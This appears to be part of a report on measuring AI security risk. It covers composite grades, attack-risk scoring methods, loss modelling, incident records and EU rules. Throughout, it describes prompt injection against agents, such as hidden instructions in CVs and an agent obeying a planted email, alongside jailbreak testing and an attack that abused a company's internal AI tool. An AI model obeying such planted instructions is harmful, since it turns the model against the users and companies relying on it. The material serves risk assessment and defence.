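A composite score also hides trade-offs in which improving one quality worsens another. Binkyte and colleagues argue that these arise because each quality requires a model to stay the same under a different change. A private model should behave much the same whether or not one person's record was in the training data, while a robust model should keep working when it moves, for example, to another hospital. But a model can improve its accuracy on the original data by using any pattern that helps, including patterns that reveal private facts or exist in only one hospital.

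They illustrate this with a simulation in which a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A patient's type of insurance improves the prediction but is sensitive, and an attacker tries to infer it from the model's predictions and the patient's lab results. Adding random noise to all the data made the predictions less accurate and still didn't stop the leak, because lab results were correlated with age, which was correlated with insurance.

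Removing insurance from the model improved both privacy and fairness, so improving one quality doesn't always worsen another. Binkyte and colleagues found that the best method on most measures kept only data with a legitimate causal connection to readmission. But the simulation gave that method the true causes, which a real hospital would have to work out. The privacy ranking also applies to only one kind of attack, and they acknowledge that membership inference could produce a different ranking and would typically favour differential privacy.

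Hugging Face found in RiskRubric's results that models with stronger security almost always did better on safety too, but that stricter protections often made models less transparent, for example because they refused requests without explaining why. If stricter protections add 10 points each to a model's security and safety scores and take 10 from its transparency score, its total rises by 2.5 points under the 2025 weights, and a buyer who looks only at the total sees a better model. Security and safety together make up 40% of that total, so if both mostly reflect how well a model resists hostile prompts, that one ability counts twice.

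### One grade or a profile

The main argument for a single grade is that people will use it. Many companies have no staff to test models, and a grade lets them exclude the worst ones quickly. Arnault Chazareix, an engineering manager at the security company GitGuardian, told ReversingLabs that RiskRubric was probably better than what most people do now, "which is nothing". A public grade may also push developers to improve security, as performance rankings have pushed them to make faster models.

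But a minimum total is a weak safeguard. Hugging Face suggests that buyers could require a total such as 75. If the total is a simple weighted average, a model that scores 90 in every other pillar could reach 75 with a privacy score of only 15 in the 2025 version, and with a privacy score of zero under the version 2 weights. CSA plans to adjust the weights for different types of system, but changing the weights can't entirely prevent this unless a failure in one pillar also limits the total.

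A profile, which lists the pillar scores separately, avoids this problem. A hospital that requires at least 80 for privacy would reject model A whatever the weights. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) suggests using the pillar scores to choose safeguards as well, such as stricter input checks for a model susceptible to injection. Profiles take more effort to use and often don't show that one model is clearly better than another, but a single grade would then only hide the choice the buyer has to make.

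Each pillar score is also an average. RiskRubric's security pillar covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks, but resistance to injection and resistance to misuse don't always improve together, as the results for Claude Opus 5.5 showed. A buyer who plans to let an agent read outside emails therefore needs a separate injection result. RiskRubric records transcripts of successful injections, which would help that buyer more than the grade.

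Grades and profiles lose value if developers train their models to pass the tests, as one executive interviewed by ReversingLabs warned. Noma replied that its software generates thousands of prompts covering 125 risky behaviours, which should make the answers harder to memorise. Neither Sima nor Hugging Face compares the scores with real incidents, so an A is evidence that a model did well on RiskRubric's tests, but not that it will cause fewer incidents.

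## Estimates of attack likelihood and financial loss

To turn an attack success rate into an expected loss, a company has to know how often real attackers will try and how much a successful attack would cost, but few companies have good data on either. Some methods estimate these values from questionnaires and published research, while others simulate losses in dollars.

### FRAME's inputs and calculation

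Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a method that ranks attacks on a machine-learning system by risk. It is meant for people who know their own system well but aren't experts in attacking one. It has three inputs:

1. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Answers between 0 and 1 describe how easily that attacker could, for example, alter the training data, and how much harm each kind of failure would do.
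2. A table, prepared with the help of experts, lists the conditions each attack needs and the kinds of harm it causes.
3. A dataset of attacks from research papers since 2010 supplies success rates. If no paper matches the attack and the system exactly, the software uses less similar cases and gives them less weight.

The software multiplies the scores for all the conditions an attack needs, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. Then:

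likelihood = feasibility × published success rate

risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

An attack with a feasibility of 0.9 and a published success rate of 70% has a likelihood of 0.63. Suppose it causes two kinds of harm, which the owner rated 0.5 and 0.6. The combined impact is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and the risk score is 5.0. If the attack also works physically, for example with a printed sign, the software calculates a second likelihood and combines it with the first.

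The impact formula printed in the paper is missing a "1 −" at the start, so it would give harmless attacks the highest scores. This is presumably a misprint, because Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with severity.

The rescaling is a more serious problem. Three attacks with feasibilities of 0.8, 0.08 and 0.008 get rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the company makes every attack ten times less feasible, the values are still 1, 0.5 and 0. FRAME can rank the attacks on one system, but its scores don't show whether that system has become safer or whether it is safer than another system.

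The published success rates also may not reflect how often real attacks succeed, because researchers tend to publish attacks that work and count successes in different ways. ChatGPT extracted the figures from the papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records.

### FRAME on an online shop's reviews

One of the six systems in the evaluation scores product reviews for an online shop, which displays the highest-scoring reviews first. The attacker poses as a buyer. Shapira and colleagues also estimated the effect of adversarial training:

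| Attack | Risk score | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Improve fake reviews by trial and error | 5.98 | 1.80 |
| Perfect fake reviews on a substitute model | 5.59 | 1.68 |
| Slow the system down by trial and error | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Slow the system down using a substitute model | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Copy the model | 2.68 | 2.68 |

The paper's new scores are the old ones multiplied by 30%, the attack's success rate after adversarial training. But the old scores already include the success rate before training, so even a defence that changed nothing would appear to reduce the risk. If the rate before training was 50%, the correct factor is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The top score would then fall only to 3.6, and fake reviews would still be the biggest risk.

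The people who worked on the six systems agreed with FRAME's rankings, and three experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But both groups saw the rankings before judging them, which may have influenced their answers. The evaluation would have been more convincing if the experts had ranked the attacks themselves first. Nobody compared the scores with real attacks, so the evaluation supports using FRAME to start a discussion about priorities, but not to estimate probabilities. The experts also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring might catch one that needs many.

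### Risk tiers in CORTEX

*CORTEX* is an alternative for organisations that want to sort risks into tiers. It divides AI failures into 29 groups and rates each group's likelihood and impact from 0 to 5. A curve converts their product into a severity between 0 and 1, and the final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × severity + 0.15 × (context + governance + residual risk) + 0.10 × (technical exposure + environment)

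For a general-purpose chatbot, the last five factors add 0.438 to every score, so even the two groups with a likelihood of zero score 0.438. Prompt injection has a severity of 0.909 and a total of 0.756, the same as training data poisoning.

Because the scoring method adds factors instead of multiplying them, a failure with zero likelihood would score 0.56 with the default values for a medical diagnosis system. That is more than the 0.54 for memorisation in the chatbot, even though the expected loss would be zero. The scores may help a company decide which systems need closer review, but they can't be converted into amounts of money.

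### AI value at risk

Banks use value at risk to describe how bad a bad year could be. If a company's 95% value at risk is $1 million a year, it should lose less than that in 95% of years. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, applies the idea to AI, using the FAIR standard. In his example, criminals poison the data of a system that ranks people, so that it favours men over women. These are the inputs, all invented:

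| | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attacker's capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| System's resistance | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity per success | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of a fine or judgment | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of the fine or judgment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

For each simulated year, a computer draws a value from each range. An attempt succeeds if the attacker's capability exceeds the system's resistance. The computer adds up the losses from successful attempts and repeats the process 1,000 times. The average simulated loss was $55,884 a year, with 10% of years below $30,743 and 10% above $87,879.

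A common formula for such ranges, (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6, gives 5.17 attempts a year and a cost of about $10,830 per success, including fines. If every attempt succeeded, the yearly loss would be about $56,000, almost exactly the simulated average, so the simulation must have treated nearly every attempt as a success. A company with a measured attack success rate could use that rate instead of the two invented percentages for capability and resistance.

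Enríquez gives the AI value at risk as $81,589. He considered the extremes of the simulation unstable, so he removed the best and worst tenths of the simulated years and took the 95th percentile of the rest. That is only the 86th percentile of all the simulated years, so losses would be higher in about one year in seven. Removing the worst years defeats the purpose of value at risk, which is to measure losses in bad years. Simulating a million years instead of a thousand would make the extremes more stable.

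### From a success rate to a yearly loss

The costs in Enríquez's example stay within narrow ranges, but real losses from security incidents can vary enormously. Suppose a company's AI agent receives 1,000 attempted injections a year, and tests suggest that 0.2% succeed. The company should expect two successes a year, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%

The median loss per success is $50,000, and the losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The spread of that curve, sigma, is 2. About two-thirds of losses are then between $6,800 and $369,000, and a few are far larger. The mean is:

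mean loss = median × e^(sigma² ÷ 2) = $50,000 × e² = about $369,000

Two successful attacks a year therefore give an expected annual loss of about $739,000. Rare large losses make the mean loss per incident more than seven times the median. The worst 5% of incidents account for 64% of the expected loss, and in about five years out of six no single incident costs as much as $739,000. A company could have several years of low losses and wrongly conclude that the estimate was too high.

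If the success rate is 2% instead, the results are:

| | 0.2% succeed | 2% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes per year | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one | 86% | Almost 100% |
| Expected loss per year | $739,000 | $7.4 million |
| Largest incident exceeds this in one year out of 20 | $2.5 million | $13.5 million |

If the success rate is ten times higher than estimated, the expected loss rises tenfold, but the largest incident in a bad year rises only about fivefold. An error of this size is quite possible, because a different attacker or a change in the safeguards can alter a measured injection rate by more than a factor of ten.

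The size of the tail is just as uncertain. If the company estimated its sigma of 2 from 20 past incidents, the true value could easily be between 1.5 and 2.9. Even if the median is exactly right, that range would put the expected loss between $0.3 million and $6.7 million a year.

The 86% also depends on the attempts being independent. In the extreme case, all 1,000 attempts are copies of one email that works either every time or never. If there is a 0.2% chance that it works, the expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one is only 0.2%, and in that case all 1,000 attempts succeed.

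### Expert votes and recorded incidents

Public records of past incidents can help estimate how often attacks happen. OWASP (2026) used such records for the first time in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of the main security risks for software built on language models. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for one-quarter of the ranking and votes from hundreds of practitioners for three-quarters, because OWASP didn't want one unusual year of data to override the practitioners' judgment.

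OWASP ranked prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, although it would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to defend against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

Defences are a plausible explanation for the low count, but attackers may also rarely try injection because older methods still work, or victims may not notice it. A company that neglects defences faces a much higher risk than the record suggests if defences explain the low count, but not if attackers rarely try. The incident count can't show which explanation is right.

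Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes misinformation as near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh overall. Leaks of sensitive information ranked similarly in both and finished second.

The count also depends on who sorts the incidents and which databases they use. In *CORTEX*, which draws mainly on the AI Incident Database, prompt injection has 42 incidents and ranks third of 29 groups. The paper describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but those listed for all the groups add up to 624.

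Neither a ranking nor a public database can supply the 1,000 attempts a year used in the example. A ranking doesn't give rates, and public databases don't record how many companies were using AI agents or how many attacks failed. A company's own logs are probably a better source, if the company corrects for false alarms. An uncorrected count from the shop's email detector, for example, would make attacks look eleven times as common as they are.

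### The share of software flaws that attackers exploit

Data on ordinary software flaws are better. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13, about twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. That share has stayed stable, but if it remains the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

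About 1% of flaws discovered with AI had been exploited in the wild, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Many of these flaws are recent, so attackers may have had less time to exploit them.

Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, which is a good reason not to prioritize fixes by severity score alone. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected system is, and what a breach would do to the business. A company that fixes exploited flaws first can postpone many severe ones that attackers aren't using.

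Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. One reason is that more organisations can now register flaws, so the published total can rise even if software hasn't become less secure. The number of exploited flaws also depends on which catalogue is used. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a medical records program that VulnCheck set up in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours and eventually used eight, none of which was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

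The 1.4% is also not a particular company's chance of being attacked. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, so the risk for a clinic that ran the program unpatched was far higher than the average. The figure is even less informative for AI agents, because an agent that obeys a planted email may have no registered flaw.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

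1. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but they had already learned who his colleagues were.
2. In September, the attackers offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test containing malware.
3. On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.
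4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying the wallets.

US authorities attributed the Binance theft to North Korean hackers (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. By November 3, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed employees' use of AI to write software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the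 other steps needed no AI.

The steps above fit Segal's account best, since the only AI involved belonged to Binance. It is harder to establish whether the attackers needed the tool. They already controlled an engineer's computer and had shown they could wait for months, so they might have found another way in.

The answer matters for anyone who collects data on losses from AI, because the losses are so heavy-tailed that how someone classifies a single event can affect the average more than all the other data. For example, if a database contained 1,000 AI incidents with an average loss of $369,000, adding the full Binance theft would raise the average to about $6.7 million.

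### Loss limits and insurance

A lognormal distribution has no maximum, but a company can often limit how much an agent can lose. Suppose the company in the example with a 0.2% success rate restricts the agent's payments and data access so that no incident can cost more than $1 million. The mean loss per incident falls from $369,000 to $181,000, which saves about $377,000 a year. Halving the attack success rate would save slightly less.

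The limit also still works if the measured success rate is lower than the true rate. Invicti reports that OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP recommends building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attack succeeds.

Insurance transfers part of the loss to someone else, but often not the most dangerous part. If the company has no such limit and buys a policy that covers the part of each loss between $100,000 and $1 million, the expected costs are:

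| Part of each loss | Who pays | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | The company | $109,000 |
| From $100,000 to $1 million | The insurer | $252,000 |
| Above $1 million | The company | $377,000 |

The insurer pays about a third of the expected loss, and the company still bears the rare, very large losses. To price the policy, the insurer needs to know how many attacks the agent faces and how many succeed given the company's permissions and safeguards. If 2% of attacks succeed, the insurer's expected payments would be $2.5 million a year, so a premium based on a 0.2% rate would be far too low.

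The wording of an insurance policy can matter as much as these figures. If a policy excluded losses caused by AI, the outcome of a disagreement like the one over Binance's tool would determine who pays.

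## What EU law requires to be measured

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure when they are used for tasks such as sorting job applications or assisting in surgery, where failures can harm people outside the company. Under EU data protection law, a developer's duties depend on how easily someone could get personal data out of a model. Neither law sets a score that a system has to reach, so developers mostly choose their own metrics and pass marks, which regulators can challenge later.

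### The duties in Article 15

Apart from its bans, the AI Act applies its strictest rules to AI systems it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The shop's email agent would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, the main provision on security, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the system. Providers (the companies that put a system on the market) can achieve this with backups, for example. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

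Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses to change what it does. Where appropriate, providers need measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't on the list, though a planted instruction could count as an input designed to make the model err.

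Researchers use some of these terms differently from Article 15. Robust accuracy measures resistance to an attacker, so in the article's terms it belongs with cybersecurity, while accuracy on foggy photos belongs with robustness. The difference matters because the paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks covers accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't mention cybersecurity. It also names no benchmark and sets no deadline.

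The article uses the word "appropriate" six times and sets no minimum score. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these rules, which it describes as largely neglected by earlier research.

### Who chooses the pass mark

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers choose these metrics and thresholds themselves, but must define them before testing.

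Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and some applicants hide instructions in their CVs to get a higher rank. The company sets a maximum attack success rate of 1%. In a fixed test, 0.5% of attacks succeed, so the software passes. But an adaptive attacker with 50 attempts per vacancy succeeds at least once in 30% of vacancies. (The figures are invented.) Article 9 doesn't settle which test the company should have used, so a regulator would have to argue that the fixed test was inappropriate.

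The company's customers might not see either result. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. It mentions metrics only for accuracy, so a provider could presumably give accuracy as 94% and describe security in words. The robustness metrics and signed test reports go into the technical documentation, which regulators can inspect but customers usually can't.

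The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests. A company could answer yes to these items even if its system performed badly, so a record that tests took place is weaker evidence than their results.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Article 15 is law but doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because technical standards were late.

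| Systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit and exams | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling CV-ranking software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid Article 15 indefinitely.

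Providers can also meet part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A system that fulfils the act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as fulfilling Article 15's, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires an "appropriate" level of security without giving a number.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to run and document adversarial tests and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. They have no official EU standard to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission had not requested one and instead pointed developers to a code of practice, which offers less legal protection than a standard would.

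### Standards still in draft

The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act. If it then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that systems conforming to it meet the corresponding legal requirements.

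The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, they agreed to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

By late October 2026, only the quality management standard had legal effect. It became applicable on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The public consultation on the draft cybersecurity standard had ended on July 15, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, Germany's standards body. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of the project for a separate robustness standard to August 4, 2026, and DIN gives the same date for accuracy. Drafting, consultation and review therefore have about 16 months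 from August 4 before Article 15 begins to apply.

Companies can use international standards in the meantime. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government, includes ISO/IEC 24029, a published series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Following the series may provide useful evidence, but doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), names more attacks than the Act. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection and classes membership inference and model theft as attacks on confidentiality. It has clauses on poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. The clause headings list types of test but no metric, such as robust accuracy or attack success rate. The acceptance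 criteria are in the full draft, which DIN sells from €149.80.

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate, but it leaves considerable room for judgment. Its definition of likelihood allows words as well as numbers, and subjective as well as objective estimates. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

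The draft standard defines an adversarial example as containing a "small perturbation", which is narrower than Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers any input designed to make the model err. Using a wig to fool a face-recognition system fits the Act's description but probably not the draft's. The draft's separate definition of model evasion would cover the wig, so a provider that tested only small pixel changes would miss part of what the standard addresses.

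In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to address how openly the standards bodies work. Their openness matters because they may end up setting the pass thresholds that legislators left out.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a model trained on personal data is itself outside the GDPR if it counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out a test for whether a model is anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

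To pass, the developer has to show that, for every person whose data went into the model, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that queries would produce it, whether or not the user meant them to. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost, the time they take and the available technology.

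The EDPB concluded that regulators have to decide case by case whether an AI model contains personal data. Earlier in 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that large language models don't store personal data at all. A Munich court later found that ChatGPT's model contained song lyrics. That case concerned copyright, but the finding makes Hamburg's general claim harder to defend.

The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". It does describe suitable evidence, such as tests against membership inference and extraction, the ratio of training data to model parameters, and records of who tested the model and how. Several measures could help, but each leaves a gap:

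| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | How often the model outputs training text | Whether it would reveal a particular person's phone number |
| Membership inference rate | Whether the model reveals who was in its training data | Whether a better attack exists |
| Epsilon | A limit on leakage under any attack | Whether the limit protects a person or only one text about them |
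| Cost per success | Whether people are reasonably likely to use an attack | How soon the attack will become cheaper |

Averages are a particular problem because the legal test covers every person. Google's test of VaultGemma found no memorised sequences, but it could only show that the true rate was below about three in a million. The model could therefore have memorised up to about 40,000 of its roughly 13 billion training sequences. The true number may be zero, and many sequences contain no personal data, but the sample alone can't establish that nobody is exposed.

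The result also depends on who can use the model. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to a company's employees may need different tests from a public one. Available technology also counts, so an unchanged model could stop being anonymous when someone invents an attack that takes fewer resources. If a developer's documentation doesn't show that its safeguards work, a regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

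The definition of personal data has also become less settled. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR, in a separate package from the AI omnibus. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject that change.

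If regulators applied this reasoning to AI, the same model could be personal data for its developer, who has the parameters and the training data, but not for a customer who sees only filtered replies. Each case would need its own extraction rate, measured with full access to the model for the developer and through the ordinary interface for the customer.

### The Measure function in the NIST framework

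NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is voluntary. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, an organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and then evaluates and documents the system's security, resilience and privacy risk. The organisation also involves independent assessors or staff who didn't build the system, and checks whether its metrics still work.

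Like Article 15, the framework sets no pass marks and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The difference is that once Article 15 applies, a European regulator can reject a provider's choices and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

NIST also advises organisations to document the risks they can't or don't measure. Doing so would improve many security reports. For example, a provider that had tested its agent for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection would record the omission, and a buyer would be less likely to assume that the agent had passed both tests.

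### Legal thresholds or context

The main argument for legal thresholds is that the word "appropriate" lets companies judge their own compliance. A provider that tests a weak system with old attacks and a lenient grader can report a low attack success rate, and a small customer can't easily contest it. A common threshold would also hold competitors to the same standard and let them check before launch whether they comply.

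A legal limit on how often attacks succeed means little unless the law also specifies the test. Claude Opus 5 would have met a 1% limit in Anthropic's July coding test, where 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but would have failed it in September, when a stronger attacker succeeded 91% of the time. But if the law specified the July attacks, developers could train their models to resist those and little else.

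The right level also depends on how people use the system. Robust image classifiers tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images, so a high minimum for robust accuracy could harm patients if applied to a medical classifier that nobody attacks. The same minimum might be too low for an identity check that criminals try to fool every day.

The AI Act does use a numerical threshold elsewhere. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate this total without simulating an attacker. The threshold determines only which models face extra duties, not how secure those models must be.

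EU payment rules come closer to setting a security threshold. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payment company may skip the usual two-step identity check for a low-risk online card payment of up to €100 if fraud accounts for no more than 0.13% of the value of such payments. The limit falls to 0.01% for payments of up to €500, where the possible loss is larger. Payment companies can apply these limits because they count actual fraud, but companies that use AI agents rarely have comparable data.

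A more practical approach for AI would be to let the pass threshold vary with context but standardise how providers justify it. Providers would have to state the attacker's knowledge and budget, include an adaptive attack, and report the judge's error rates. Article 9 already requires them to set the threshold before testing. The unfinished standards could add the other requirements and set numerical limits for narrow uses such as face recognition, where testers can agree on which masks and photographs to try.
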